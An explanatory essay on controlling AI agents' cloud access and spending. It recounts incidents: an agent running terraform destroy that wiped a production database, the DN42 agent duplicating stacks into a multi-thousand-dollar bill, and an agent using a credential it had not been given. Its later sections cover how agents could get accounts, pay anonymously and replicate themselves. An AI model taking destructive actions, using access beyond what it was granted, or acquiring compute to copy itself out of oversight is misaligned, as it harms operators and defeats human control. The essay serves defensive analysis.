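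Grigorev noticed the long list of new resources, stopped the process and asked the agent to delete the duplicates. Meanwhile, he copied the old Terraform folder across. The agent unpacked it and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the course platform. It then said that `terraform destroy` would be cleaner than deleting items one by one. He thought this sounded logical and let it continue.

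The command removed the database, which contained two and a half years of students' work, along with the network, the servers and the automatic backups. AWS's support staff found a copy he couldn't see and restored it about 24 hours after the deletion. The accident began with a small setup mistake on a new laptop (Fortune, 2026), but the mistake did so much damage because one credential could delete both the duplicates and the real platform.

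The agent broke no written rule here, and a stricter prompt might not have helped, since it was apparently trying to do what Grigorev had asked. Grigorev could have stopped it, but he found the plan reasonable because he didn't know that the state file had changed.

If the new website had been in its own account, with a role that had no access to the course platform, AWS would have refused to delete the database, whatever the state file listed. Grigorev has since turned on deletion protection, which makes AWS reject deletion requests until someone turns it off. This stops an agent only if its role can't turn the protection off. He also now runs all Terraform commands himself and is considering separate accounts.

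### Instructions and permissions do different jobs

An instruction is part of the text a model uses to produce its next action. It usually affects what the model does, but the model doesn't have to follow it, and a later message or a misleading web page may outweigh it. The provider receives only a signed request, which it checks against fixed rules, so whether the request is allowed doesn't depend on what the agent has read or how confident it is.

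But if a role has permission to delete resources, AWS allows disastrous deletions as well as sensible ones, unless the operator has separated the resources by account, name or label. Within what the role allows, only the agent's instructions and the model's judgement limit what it does. AWS advises operators to assume that an agent may use any permission it has, including by mistake or because someone has planted text to mislead it.

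The PocketOS case shows another limit of permissions, because they belong to a credential and the agent found a different one. Giving an agent a narrow role achieves little if the same machine holds a file with a broader key. It is safer to run the agent on a machine, or in an isolated part of one, that has no credentials except the agent's own. Agents in later cases also used systems that nobody had given them, so the risk is not just theoretical.

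### The case against narrow permissions

Operators usually object that narrow permissions are a nuisance. Every missing permission stops the agent until somebody adds it, so an operator who wanted to save time may spend hours approving requests. The problem is worse for agents than for ordinary software. An engineer can list the operations a program will call by reading its code, but an agent chooses its operations as it runs, so nobody can write the full list in advance.

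People therefore take shortcuts. AWS reports that developers often give agents their own administrator role, or a shared one, and add permissions over time without removing old ones. It gives no figures for how common this is, but both habits are plausible because they save time in the short term.

Even carefully written policies can go wrong. AWS has published two sample policies meant to let agents manage EKS, its service for running software containers, only through the dedicated tool server. The one in AWS's March post denies any EKS request whose label doesn't match that server. A request from a developer working in a terminal has no label, and IAM treats a missing label as a mismatch, so this policy would lock the developer out as well. The one in AWS's post on agent access adds a one-line condition that restricts the denial to requests from tool servers.

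A rule that blocks too little is harder to notice, because nobody's work stops. Earlier versions of AWS's tool server had their own permissions, and some customers may have denied these to keep agents out. AWS now says that such rules have no effect and that customers must rewrite them. A company that missed the change could wrongly believe it had blocked the tool server. Overly strict rules do stop people's work, which is also why AWS urges customers to test an SCP on a few accounts before applying it to all of them.

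I think the reply is right about lists of individual permissions but much weaker against coarse limits. A company can give an agent an account with nothing valuable inside, deny it the power to create identities, and rule out machines it has no reason to rent, all without predicting its every operation. Inside that account the agent can have broad permissions and rarely needs to stop and ask. Grigorev's saving of $5 to $10 a month gives some idea of what the separation would have cost him.

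## How quotas and billing controls limit spending

Permissions determine which machines an agent can start, but not how many it runs or what they cost in total. The controls on number and cost take effect at different times, and several of them do not stop machines that are already running.

| Control | When it acts | Effect on a running machine |
|---|---|---|
| Quota | When the agent requests a machine | None |
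| Capacity shortage | When the agent requests or restarts a machine | None, except that the provider may take back spot machines |
| Budget alert | After recorded spending passes a set sum | None, unless someone responds |
| Automatic budget action | After recorded spending passes a set sum | Depends on the action; blocking new machines leaves old ones running |
| Prepaid credit | When the balance runs out | Service usually stops, unless the account tops itself up |
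| Hard spending cap | When spending reaches the limit | The provider stops it |

A capacity shortage can save a customer money, but only by luck, since the provider may have machines free again an hour later. The other controls are deliberate, and their importance depends on how fast an agent can spend. The fullest public account of an agent overspending on servers comes from a hobby network called DN42.

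### The DN42 bill

Volunteers run DN42 to practise network engineering. They link their machines over private connections and use the same routing technology as the internet's backbone. *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (Lan Tian, 2026) is a first-hand account of what happened when an agent tried to join.

On 9 May 2026, an account named JertLinc3522 opened an issue on the site that hosts DN42's registry. The poster identified itself as an AI agent whose user wanted an index of the network. Its instructions barred it from writing code in git repositories, so it asked an administrator to register it by the following week, when its AWS key would expire. The volunteers closed the issue and pointed the agent to the registration guide. When it replied that it needed its user's permission to write code, they told it to ask the user.

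The user agreed, according to *An AI Agent Burned $6,531 on AWS to Scan a Hobby Network* (2026), a blog post written with AI assistance that draws on Lan Tian's account. Later that day the agent submitted a registration and a plan to scan DN42's whole IPv6 address block every hour at 100 gigabits per second. It had chosen five m8g.12xlarge servers. AWS lists each with 48 virtual processors and a 22.5-gigabit network connection, so five could just about reach the planned speed.

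No amount of hardware would have made the plan work. The block contains 2^120 addresses, or about 10^36. One DN42 member estimated that covering a single subnet of 2^64 addresses at 100 gigabits per second would take on the order of a thousand years. The block has room for 2^56 such subnets. The traffic would also have overwhelmed the other members, many of whom use small rented servers with connections of one gigabit per second or less.

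DN42's members don't generally object to scans. Lan Tian explains that people usually announce a scan on the mailing list, let others opt out and keep to a reasonable rate. InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* reports that community members thought a $5-a-month server could have handled the work. The agent asked the volunteers to approve the registration quickly, saying its cluster was already running and using up credits every hour.

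The volunteers responded by wasting the agent's time, having agreed in their chat channel to run up the operator's model and AWS costs. They asked it to do calculations about scan times and to provide an opt-out procedure, and it ended up building a website that listed members' "happiness level". Their requests may therefore account for some of the final bill.

After about a day the operator stopped the agent, citing the cost and the number of charges on their card. An email to the mailing list then gave the AWS bill as $6,531.30 and requested donations in the cryptocurrency Ethereum. The members refused. The operator later said that AWS had cut the bill to $1,894, and that the agent had deployed the same CloudFormation template many times. CloudFormation groups the resources it creates from a template into a named stack. Deploying the template again under the same name updates those resources,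 but a new name creates another copy, so the agent presumably used new names. According to the operator, the copies included servers, load balancers and Lambda functions, which are short programs that AWS runs on demand.

The size of the bill is uncertain. Kelly, whose company Waxell sells spending controls for agents, notes that the operator reported it and nobody has checked it independently. Readers must sign in to see the original issue, and the email is missing from the public archive. One DN42 member suspected a scam after the first message, and the later request for cryptocurrency makes that suspicion more reasonable. But the explanation is technically plausible, since a person with a broad AWS key could duplicate a stack in the same way.

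### What five servers cost

The five servers in the agent's plan explain only a small part of the bill. Vantage's *m8g.4xlarge* lists the version with 16 virtual processors at $0.71808 an hour, and the 48-processor version is three times as large. Holori's *AWS m8g.xlarge Price*, updated in the month of the incident, lists a 4-processor version in AWS's Virginia region at $0.1795 an hour, which is the same price per processor.

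```
one server             3 × $0.71808  =   $2.15 an hour
five servers           5 × $2.154    =  $10.77 an hour
five servers for a day 24 × $10.77   = $258.51
```

That is about 4% of the reported bill. To run up the whole bill with servers of this type, the agent would have needed about 126 of them running for the full 24 hours, or 25 copies of the original set. Members of the chat channel guessed that the servers were in Singapore, where prices may differ, but a regional price difference could not explain a gap this large.

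One member who refused to donate complained of agents "spinning up 30 aws servers". That may not have been an actual count, but thirty servers of this size would have cost about $1,550 in a day, less than a quarter of the bill. The rest probably came from further copies, load balancers, Lambda functions and data transfer. AWS charges for data leaving its network, and Lan Tian's account includes a section on wasting the agent's outbound traffic.

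The duplication therefore cost much more than the original choice of server. A person reviewing the agent's plan might have objected to five large machines for a hobby project, but would still have expected a bill of about $260 a day.

### A limit on the loss

An operator can estimate the worst case from the rate of spending and the time it takes to stop it:

```
loss ≤ r × (d + s)

r = highest spending rate, in dollars per hour
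d = hours until someone or something detects the problem
s = hours from detection until the spending stops
```

The DN42 bill averaged about $272 an hour over 24 hours. At that rate, stopping the agent after 15 minutes would have limited the loss to about $68. The actual loss would probably have been lower, because the copies accumulated over time. Running only the first five servers for those 15 minutes would have cost $2.69. That accumulation also means the hourly rate must have been above $272 near the end, so an operator estimating the worst case should use the peak rate rather than the average.

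The formula also assumes the agent pays by the hour, but AWS sells discounted reservations that commit a customer for one or three years. Vantage lists a three-year rate of $0.326 an hour for the 16-processor machine, which comes to about $25,700 over the term for one server of the size the agent chose. An agent with permission to buy reservations could commit its operator to that sum before any alert arrived. Few agents need this permission, so operators can deny it.

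Stopping an agent also doesn't stop its machines. The DN42 agent's key was due to expire the following week, but seven days at the average rate would have cost about $45,700. Once the key expired, the agent could not have used it to start new servers or shut down the existing ones. Those servers would have kept running, and AWS would have kept charging for them.

### What a quota would have done

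A quota limits the spending rate, *r*, before anything goes wrong. AWS measures this quota in virtual processors, so the five servers needed a quota of at least 240. With a quota of 32, AWS would have refused even the first server, which needed 48.

The agent could then have looked for a smaller machine, such as the m8g.8xlarge, which has exactly 32 virtual processors and costs about $1.44 an hour, or $34 a day. A second machine would have exceeded the quota, so deploying the template again would not have produced another server. The operator would have lost far less money, but the one permitted machine has a 15-gigabit connection, which could still overwhelm a DN42 member on a one-gigabit link.

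Quotas also have gaps. AWS applies the processor quota separately in each region, so an agent that reaches the limit in Virginia can try Singapore, unless a service control policy confines it to one region. The quota covers only virtual processors. Load balancers and Lambda functions have separate limits, and AWS charges for data transfer by volume. An agent can also request a higher quota through the API if its role includes that permission. Operators can usually withhold this permission too without affecting the agent's work.

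Cloud providers set separate quotas for GPU machines. AWS's default quota for its P family, which includes the p5 machines in the earlier policy example, has long been zero for new accounts, and Google Cloud has given many new projects no GPUs until the customer requests them. A new customer with a valid card and full permissions may therefore be unable to rent even one large GPU machine on the first day. Quotas limit an agent less in an established company's account if engineers there have already obtained a high GPU quota for their own projects, because the agent shares that quota.

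Setting the right quota also takes judgement. A quota just above normal use will block an agent during a legitimate burst of work, such as running a large set of tests, while a generous one allows a higher bill. Kelly points out that quotas also don't account for what a particular run has already spent. Two small servers left on for a year can cost more than fifty that run for an hour.

### Why budget alerts arrive late

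Budget alerts are meant to shorten the detection delay, *d*. They are slow because they rely on billing data, which a provider can produce only after measuring usage, applying prices and adding up the results. AWS says it updates the billing data behind its Budgets service at least once a day. It refreshes Budgets information up to three times a day, usually 8 to 12 hours apart.

Suppose an operator sets a $50 budget and an agent spends at DN42's average rate. The agent passes $50 in about 11 minutes. If the charges first show up in an update 12 hours after the agent started, it has spent about $3,270 by then. If they take a full day to show up, it has spent about as much as the DN42 bill. A $10 budget would barely help, since the agent would pass it nine minutes earlier and the operator would still wait for the same update.

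AWS explains that daily budget alerts compare the threshold with the previous day's spending, because the data refreshes too rarely to judge a day in progress. The alerts therefore can't give same-day warning, but they are still useful for catching small, steady overspending that a monthly budget might not reveal for weeks.

AWS also offers Cost Anomaly Detection, a free service that looks for unusual spending without a fixed threshold. Private DevOps, a consultancy, says it runs about three times a day on data that can be 24 hours old. A new monitor takes a day to start working, and it needs ten days of history on a newly used AWS service before it can detect anomalies there. An agent could therefore spend heavily on a new service during that period without triggering an alert.

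Many customers learn about these delays from a bill. In *Charges exceed budget notifications by multiples*, a student of AWS reports setting a budget to prevent charges and exceeding it several times over before the first notice arrived. Wang's *How a 4-Hour Overnight Fine-Tune for My Boyfriend Became a £11,550 Google Cloud Bill* describes a similar unexpected bill on Google Cloud after an overnight job. Both customers were doing the work themselves, so the problem predates agents. An agent makes it worse mainly because it can keep sending requests while its operator is asleep.

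Even up-to-date billing data doesn't help if nobody looks at it. In *Amazon spent $1.8 million on a failed AI project*, Jacobs cites internal discussions seen by the Financial Times and reports that an Amazon project went 860% over budget and that nobody noticed for five months. The project used a Claude model to match authors with product listings. Another project, in logistics, ran up $134,000 in extra costs over more than two weeks before anyone caught it. Billing delays of about a day can explain very little of either overrun. Kelly notes that the public record of the DN42 case doesn't show whether the operator had set up any alerts, so the case shows that no control worked in time, but not that AWS's alerts failed.

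### What an automatic action can stop

AWS lets customers attach an action to a budget, which shortens the response time, *s*. In AWS's example, the action applies an IAM policy that denies permission to provision more resources. Spot's *Quick Guide to AWS Budgets* explains that an action can run automatically or wait for a person's approval.

A budget action that blocks new machines keeps hourly spending from rising but doesn't reduce it. If an agent's servers already cost $272 an hour, they will cost another $2,180 over the next eight hours while the operator sleeps. An AWS budget action can also stop servers that are already running, but the customer has to select them when setting it up, so it will miss any that a runaway agent creates later. To catch those, an operator needs a small program that finds everything the agent has started and shuts it down. The program should run under a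 credential that the agent can't use, or the agent might switch it off while trying to fix an apparent fault.

Budget actions also depend on the same billing data as the alerts. They save the time a person would take to read an email and log in, but they can't prevent spending in the hours before the data arrives.

One reason to require approval before billing controls act is that cost estimates can be wrong. TechSpot's *AWS billing goes haywire* (2026) reports that a pricing error in July 2026 produced absurd figures in AWS customers' estimated bills. Bill Radjewski, whose bill had never exceeded two cents a month, received an alert for $1.5 billion. An automatic action based on such an estimate could have blocked a company's engineers or shut down working servers. AWS paused its estimates while it dealt with the error and was still filling in corrected data hours later, so customers relying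 on those estimates would also have had trouble spotting real overspending.

Automatic shutdown makes sense for test servers, where a false alarm usually does less harm than a night of runaway spending. It may be better to alert a person if the account runs a live shop or a hospital system. A company that gives its agent a separate account can use automatic shutdown there without risking the rest of its business.

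### Alerts on the request

An operator can get a much earlier warning by watching requests. When an agent asks for a server, the request includes the type and number of machines, and AWS's CloudTrail service records it within minutes. The cost builds up only as the machine runs, and then has to pass through the billing system. According to InfoQ, the billing record appears about a day after the CloudTrail record.

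Tobias Schmidt, an AWS consultant quoted by InfoQ, recommends sending an alert whenever someone launches a large instance. In the DN42 case, an alert on `RunInstances` could have reported the first 48-processor server within minutes. InfoQ also suggests an alert on `CreateStack`, the operation that creates a CloudFormation stack. With that alert, the operator could have noticed the duplicate stack before its cost appeared on any bill.

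Stopping the spending within 15 minutes still requires someone to be available. If the record takes five minutes to appear and the operator takes ten to respond, the loss at DN42's average rate is $68. The loss rises to about $2,200 if the alert arrives at midnight and the operator doesn't read it until 8 a.m. An automatic response can avoid that delay, and the harm from a mistaken one is easier to limit here because the response can target the machine that set off the alert.

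An agent that starts and stops small servers all day would produce hundreds of routine alerts, which people soon learn to ignore. Alerts on large machines or repeated stacks are more useful, but they would miss overspending from a slow accumulation of small servers, which a daily budget can catch.

Kelly argues for checking each action before it reaches the provider. The agent would send its requests to a gateway, which could refuse to start a server or hold the request for a person to approve. This would reduce the detection delay to almost nothing for the actions it covers. Kelly, whose company sells such a gateway, acknowledges its limits. An agent that still has its own AWS credential can bypass it, and Waxell's budget policy counts spending on models, not the cloud bill. The approval step is therefore the more dependable part of the proposal, because it doesn't rely on billing data.

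### Prepaid credit and hard caps

If service stops when prepaid credit runs out, the customer can't lose more than the balance. Automatic refills remove that protection. In *AI makes mistakes, too*, Albergotti (2026) describes how an agent in OpenAI's Codex app got stuck reviewing the same data while he was travelling. Each time his credit ran low, OpenAI charged him another $5, sometimes more than 20 times in a day. He had set no limit on the top-ups, which totalled nearly $500. Many small charges can also look less alarming on a card statement than one large bill.

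Albergotti was paying for model use, not servers, and spending limits are more developed for model use. Goldstuck, in *AWS re:Invent*, reports that AWS has introduced Bedrock Gateway for Bedrock, its service for using AI models from various companies. The gateway can give each user, group or application a dollar budget and enforce it before a request reaches the model. Such a cap is relatively easy to enforce because a model request ends quickly, and the provider can estimate its maximum cost from the length of the input and the limit on the reply. When a customer requests a server, the provider doesn't know when the customer will turn it off.

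A cap on model use can prevent a large loss even when no agent is involved. InfoQ describes a three-person agency that normally paid AWS $10 to $15 a month and was charged $14,000 in a single day. Human attackers had stolen access keys from one of its servers and used them to run Claude models on Bedrock.

The attackers spent about $580 an hour, more than twice the DN42 average, without renting a server, so a quota on virtual processors would not have affected them. The agency had planned to use Haiku, a cheaper Claude model, for a chatbot that should have cost less than $100, but its keys allowed full access to Bedrock, where every model was enabled by default. Restricting the keys to Haiku would have made the theft less profitable. A dollar cap enforced before each request could have stopped it, if the attackers could not use the stolen keys to reach the models by another route.

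A limit on model spending would have done little to reduce the DN42 bill, because most or all of it came from infrastructure. An operator could have capped the agent's model use at $5 and still been billed thousands of dollars for servers and traffic, since one short command can start a machine that runs for weeks. An agent that rents servers also needs a spending cap on the cloud account.

Caps that shut off services exist, but usually with conditions. Azure has long applied a spending limit to accounts that run on free or included credit. When the credit runs out, Azure disables the customer's services until the next billing period or until the customer removes the limit. Pay-as-you-go customers have not normally had this option. Google Cloud documents how customers can build their own cap, using a small program that disconnects a project from its billing account when a budget notice arrives.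 This shuts down the project's paid services, but it relies on delayed cost data, so the final bill can exceed the budget.

Providers also have a good reason not to impose hard spending caps on everyone. Disks cost money even after a server stops, so a provider could bring spending to zero only by deleting the customer's data or storing it for free. Google warns that disconnecting billing can permanently destroy some resources. A company would rarely risk its main database to avoid a surprise bill, but it might accept that risk for an account containing only an agent's temporary test servers.

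## How an agent could get an account and pay for it

The permissions, quotas and budgets described so far apply to existing accounts. An agent without an account has to sign up with a provider, but since April 2026 some providers have let agents skip most of the sign-up process if a person takes responsibility for them.

### What each sign-up check establishes

A provider mainly wants to know that a new customer will pay and won't use its machines for spam or attacks. No single check can show this, so providers combine several.

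| Check | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Code sent by email | The customer can read that mailbox | Who the customer is |
| Code sent by phone | The customer can receive messages on that number | Whose number it is |
| CAPTCHA | The customer solved the puzzle | Whether a person did it, since models can now read images |
| Payment card | A bank will accept a charge | Whether the cardholder agreed |
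| Acceptance of terms | The customer ticked a box | Whether the customer can legally make a contract |
| Identity document | The document looks genuine and, often, matches a live photograph | Who will control the account afterwards |

The email and phone checks do little to identify anyone, but they make opening hundreds of accounts slower and more expensive. The card does more to identify people, because banks in most countries have to verify their customers' identities. The provider doesn't see the bank's records, but investigators can usually trace a card to its holder.

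Large providers tend to ask new customers for identity documents only when a sign-up looks risky or the country's laws require it.

These checks don't affect an agent that already has its operator's key, but they are an obstacle for one that tries to complete them itself. RepliBench, published by the UK AI Security Institute in April 2025, found that models could rent machines from cloud providers but struggled to pass KYC checks. Those models are now well over a year old, and current ones may do better.

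### The Cloudflare and Stripe scheme

Cloudflare runs a large network that hosts websites and small programs, and Stripe processes online payments. On 30 April 2026, Cloudflare (2026) announced a protocol it had designed with Stripe. The protocol lets an agent open a Cloudflare account, start a paid subscription, register a web domain and receive an API token. The user doesn't have to visit Cloudflare's dashboard or give the agent a card number. Stripe offers the service through a command-line tool called Stripe Projects.

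Suppose a user asks a coding agent to build a website and put it on a new domain. The user has already logged in to Stripe and saved a card there. The agent can then issue these commands:

```
stripe projects init
stripe projects catalog
stripe projects add cloudflare/registrar:domain
```

The first command sets up a project. The second handles discovery by returning a catalogue of services with their plans and prices. The agent picks a service based on the user's request, and the user need not have heard of the provider. This saves the user some research, but it also means the agent may decide which companies its user does business with. Manic (2026), in *Stripe Projects Opens Cloud Infrastructure Buying To AI Agents*, predicts that vendors without a catalogue that agents can read will have to "rebuild under pressure".

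The third command starts the authorization step. Stripe tells Cloudflare who the signed-in user is. If that user's email address already has a Cloudflare account, Cloudflare asks the user to approve the agent's access through OAuth, a common standard for giving one service access to an account at another. Otherwise, Cloudflare immediately creates an account and sends credentials to the Stripe tool, which makes them available to the agent. New customers therefore have fewer steps to complete than existing ones.

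For payment, Stripe sends Cloudflare a token that stands in for the user's card. Render, a participating hosting company, says Stripe creates a separate token for each provider, which then bills as usual. The agent never sees the card number. If the user hasn't saved a card, the agent has to ask for one.

At the end the agent has a working API token and a budget. The token carries the same risks as the credentials in the earlier sections. According to Stripe's guide, the tool writes credentials in plain text to a file that only the user's login can read. An agent running under that login can also read the file, which it needs to do its job. But the PocketOS agent found its token in an unrelated file, and a project set up this way could leave several providers' keys in one place.

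Stripe offers some protection against this. Banna's *Stripe Projects adds new agent integrations, more providers, and custom developer controls* describes separate development and production environments, each with its own credentials. Agents start in the development environment, and Banna claims that even an agent that goes "off-script" can't affect production. That seems too strong, because Stripe's guide gives a one-line command for switching environments. An agent that can run the tool could presumably switch, unless the user keeps the production credentials somewhere else.

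### Who vouches, who agrees and who is liable

Cloudflare relies on Stripe to attest to the user's identity, but the announcement doesn't specify how thoroughly Stripe has checked it. Stripe may verify a user's identity, according to its terms for developers, so it may not have done so in every case. At a minimum, Cloudflare learns that someone has signed in to a Stripe account under a particular email address. A paid service also requires a working card.

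Cloudflare invites any platform with signed-in users to do what Stripe does, so a company that makes a coding agent could open Cloudflare accounts for its own customers. The quality of the identity check then depends on the platform, and some might ask for only an email address.

Cloudflare also says that a person must accept its terms of service, but this can take very little human involvement. Stripe's tool has an option, `--accept-tos`, that accepts a provider's terms without asking anyone, and Stripe's command reference includes it in an example meant to run without prompts. People rarely read such terms either, so it matters more in practice who is liable for what the agent buys.

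Stripe's terms (2026) make the user responsible for every transaction by the agent, "even if you did not authorize or review the transaction". This includes purchases that exceed the agent's authority or result from a model's hallucinations, with an exception for technical errors by Stripe. The user must be an adult acting as a business or professional and must not be under government sanctions. Stripe can suspend access at any time without a reason.

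The user is also the provider's customer, not Stripe's. Stripe gives the provider details such as the user's name and email address, so the provider knows whom to contact if the agent's website sends spam. A user in the DN42 operator's position could still ask the provider to reduce the bill, as that operator says AWS did, but these terms would give the user little basis for the request.

### The $100 limit

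According to Cloudflare, Stripe sets a default limit of $100 a month on what the agent can spend with any one provider. Kernel, a participating company that rents web browsers to agents, warns that the default is often $50. Stripe may have changed the default or set it differently for different users. Stripe's guide explains how to change the limit but doesn't give a default, so users would have to check their own account to find theirs.

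Stripe confirms that each provider has a separate limit, so if a user sets a limit of $100 and the agent uses three providers, the total can reach $300. With 60 providers, far more than an ordinary project needs, it could reach $6,000, not far below the reported DN42 bill. To cap the total, the user has to set a limit for each provider so that the limits add up to the budget.

Kernel says that charges above the limit fail, but a failed charge doesn't by itself stop a service. If the agent has bought something billed by use, the payment may fail after the usage that caused it. The provider then has to decide whether to cut the service off or let it run and pursue the debt. InfoQ (2026) quotes the programmer Simon Willison complaining that Cloudflare still had no hard billing caps for Workers, its service for running small programs.

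Users can raise the limit from the command line with `stripe projects billing update`, and Stripe documents a form of the command that skips the prompts. Its guide mentions no separate approval for raising the limit, so an agent might be able to raise its own, unless Stripe adds a check that the guide doesn't describe. A card with a low limit set by the bank would be safer, because the agent can't change that limit through Stripe's tool.

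### Which providers have joined

In April 2026, Cloudflare described Stripe Projects as an open beta. Stripe's command reference calls it a "developer preview" and warns that commands might change, but the main guide doesn't label it a preview. Banna counted 49 providers, and Stripe's guide now advertises more than 60.

Stripe's list includes the hosting companies Vercel, Netlify, Render, Railway and Fly.io, as well as sellers of databases, email, telephone services and sandboxes (isolated machines for running code). It does not include AWS, Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud, or specialist GPU clouds such as CoreWeave and Lambda.

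An agent can therefore use the scheme to get its user a website, a database or a modest server, but not to open an AWS account and request the p5 machines discussed earlier. That could change if a large cloud provider joined, but the agent would then face the same low starting quotas as any other new customer.

### Sixty minutes without an account

In June 2026 Cloudflare went further and let agents deploy software without signing up. Chatterjee, Martinho and Irvine-Broque explain in *Temporary Cloudflare Accounts for AI agents* that an agent working in the background can't continue when a sign-up page needs someone to click a button in a browser. Instead, the agent can add `--temporary` to the usual deployment command, and Cloudflare creates a temporary account, issues an API token and returns a link.

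A person can open the link within 60 minutes, sign in or sign up, and keep everything the agent has built. Otherwise Cloudflare deletes the account. Until then, the agent can test and replace its program repeatedly. According to Cloudflare's documentation, the tool prints a notice that continuing means accepting the terms of service. In an unattended session, the agent might accept the terms before any person sees the notice.

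Cloudflare's temporary accounts are one way for an agent to get a little computing without a card, a phone or a named customer. Cloudflare's *Temporary accounts for AI agent deployments* (2026) lists the available products, which include Workers, some databases and message queues but no virtual machines. Each Worker has 128 megabytes of memory, far too little to hold a large language model. InfoQ reports that the accounts also have rate limits and abuse checks, which presumably make it harder for an agent to keep running by opening one short-lived account after another.

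### An agent with no person behind it

An agent that isn't acting for a person or company can't truthfully claim to meet the terms of the Stripe scheme, which require an adult who can make a contract. It could make the claim anyway, and a provider would discover the lie only by checking. Getting a card is a more practical obstacle, because banks issue cards to people and companies they have identified. The agent would need someone else's card, a person willing to open an account for it, or a way to pay without a bank.

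Cryptocurrency offers such a way, because a wallet is essentially a secret key for signing payments, and software can create one without applying to anyone. Companies are also starting to sell wallets made for agents. *Cloudflare Gives AI Agents Wallets That Pay For What They Access* (Manic, 2026) reports that Cloudflare announced wallets and optional identity for agents on 4 August. Website owners could already charge crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, and the new arrangement extends paid access to other callers and resources.

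The seller of a single web page can easily make identity optional, because it has no need to know who the buyer was once it has delivered the page. A server may run for months, during which the host might receive complaints about it or need to warn the customer of a fault, so the host may want a name even if the customer has paid in advance.

A new wallet is also empty, so someone has to put money in it or the agent has to earn enough to cover its own expenses, which the next section discusses. Exchanges that turn ordinary money into cryptocurrency generally have to identify their customers. Most cryptocurrencies also record every transaction publicly, so investigators may be able to trace the money even if the host never asked for a name.

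Some hosting companies accept cryptocurrency and ask for little more than an email address, so a customer with a wallet needs neither a card nor a verified identity. These hosts mostly sell small virtual machines for a few dollars a month. Such a machine can run an agent's scaffold, which sends requests to a model hosted elsewhere, but it can't run a large model. Some online marketplaces also take cryptocurrency for single GPUs or machines with several.

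Large clusters are much harder to rent this way. A cluster for training a leading model has thousands of GPUs joined by a fast network, and sellers usually negotiate contracts that last months or years. They want to know who will owe the money, even if the law doesn't require them to ask. An anonymous buyer could perhaps offer to pay the full sum in advance, but such a large order from an unknown customer would probably attract the scrutiny the buyer was trying to avoid.

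### Proposals to check who buys computing power

Researchers and governments have proposed making identity checks compulsory. They were mostly concerned about people, particularly foreign hackers and companies evading export controls, but the same checks would affect an agent trying to buy servers.

Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed adapting a banking practice to cloud computing. The US government would require cloud providers to identify customers who use more than a threshold amount of computing power, keep records and report high-risk customers. The threshold would change over time so that the scheme covered developers of the most capable models and exempted most other customers. The United States already restricted exports of advanced chips, but a company that couldn't buy the chips could sometimes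 rent them through a cloud. Egan and Heim noted that a provider can cut off rented computing at any time, whereas a government can't easily recover a chip after its sale.

The US Commerce Department published a broader proposal on 29 January 2024. It drew on two presidential orders, one from January 2021 about foreign hackers using American servers and one from October 2023 about AI. Under the proposed rule, American providers would have to:

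- work out which customers were foreign and verify those customers' identities
- record names, addresses, sources of payment, email addresses, telephone numbers and internet addresses
- make sure that foreign resellers of their services ran similar checks
- report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks

Commerce accepted comments until the end of April 2024 and had not issued a final rule when President Trump revoked the 2023 order on 20 January 2025. The revocation removed the main basis for the reports on AI training. The identity checks were based on the 2021 order, which Trump signed at the end of his first term and which remained in force. Commerce had not made the checks final by mid-2025, so American cloud providers had no general duty under this proposal to identify their customers at that point, though this may have changed since.

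The two parts of the rule would have affected agents very differently. The 2023 order set a provisional reporting threshold of 10^26 operations for training a model. A p5.48xlarge has eight GPUs, each of which can perform roughly 10^15 operations a second at best:

```
10^26 ÷ (8 × 10^15 per second) = 1.25 × 10^10 seconds
                               ≈ 400 years
```

An agent could run one of these machines for centuries without reaching the threshold. A scheme like Egan and Heim's would also miss small purchases, because they aimed it at large ones. The identity checks in the Commerce proposal had no such threshold. The 2021 order defined cloud services broadly enough to include free trials, so the rule might have covered Cloudflare's temporary accounts. But only foreign customers had to prove who they were, and the rule had no provision for a customer that was neither American nor foreign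 because it wasn't a person.

### Objections and replies

**Cost.** If a document check costs $2, that is trivial for a customer who spends $50,000 a month on GPUs but a large part of the first month's income from someone renting a $5 server. The provider also loses customers who give up halfway and has to pay staff to review doubtful cases. Supporters of KYC can reply that a spending threshold would exempt small customers. A threshold works well for monitoring the training of large models, but badly for stopping an unsupervised agent from renting its first server, which may be one of the cheapest on sale.

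**Privacy.** A small host that has to collect passports becomes an attractive target for thieves, and some customers, such as dissidents running a news site, have good reasons to stay anonymous. A specialist company could do the check and tell the host only that the customer had passed, much as Stripe attests to a user's identity for Cloudflare. This would do more to prevent theft than to protect dissidents, because the host would hold less sensitive data but the specialist would still have a record that a government could demand.

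**Resellers.** A cloud provider may know which company bought a block of servers but not which customers that company rents them to. The Commerce proposal would have made American providers responsible for their foreign resellers' checks on customers and required them to drop resellers that didn't comply. Providers would have struggled to enforce this through several layers of contracts. Platforms that open accounts for their users' agents could add another layer, and a rule would have to specify which company checks the customer.

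**Foreign providers.** Customers who dislike American rules can rent from a host elsewhere. India's experience suggests this concern is realistic. In April 2022 its cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, ordered data centres, cloud providers and sellers of virtual private networks (VPNs) to keep verified customer details for at least five years. Several large VPN companies, including ExpressVPN and NordVPN, removed their servers from India but kept serving customers there from other countries. Egan and Heim proposed seeking similar rules abroad. That is more feasible for large GPU clusters, which relatively few companies own, than for small servers, which thousands of hosts sell.

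Even a universal rule would not cover stolen keys, because the victim has already passed the checks and the provider's records would lead investigators to the wrong person.

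## What an agent needs to run and maintain a copy of itself

An agent that has obtained a server still has to install a copy of itself there. Researchers call this autonomous replication when the agent gets the copy working without human help. An agent consists of a model and the scaffold around it. The scaffold is small and cheap to run, but a large model can take up hundreds of gigabytes and need a machine that costs more per month than most people earn.

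### Two kinds of copy

OpenClaw is an open-source scaffold that people can run with a model of their choice. A few text files describing an agent's personality and recording its history distinguish it from other OpenClaw agents. *Personality Self-Replicators* (2026), an essay on how such agents might spread, puts these files at about 50 kilobytes. In the essay's harmless example, a user called Alice tells her agent to copy itself to the hosting company DigitalOcean. The agent uses her credentials to create a small server, downloads OpenClaw's public code, copies its own files to the server and starts the program.

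Alice's agent and its copy both use a model that runs on the computers of a developer such as Anthropic or OpenAI. Each one sends text to the developer, and the model's next action is sent back. Each request includes a key, and the developer charges the key's owner. If the owner or the developer revokes the key, the next request fails. The copy's server keeps running, but the copy can't get its next action from the model unless its scaffold has another key.

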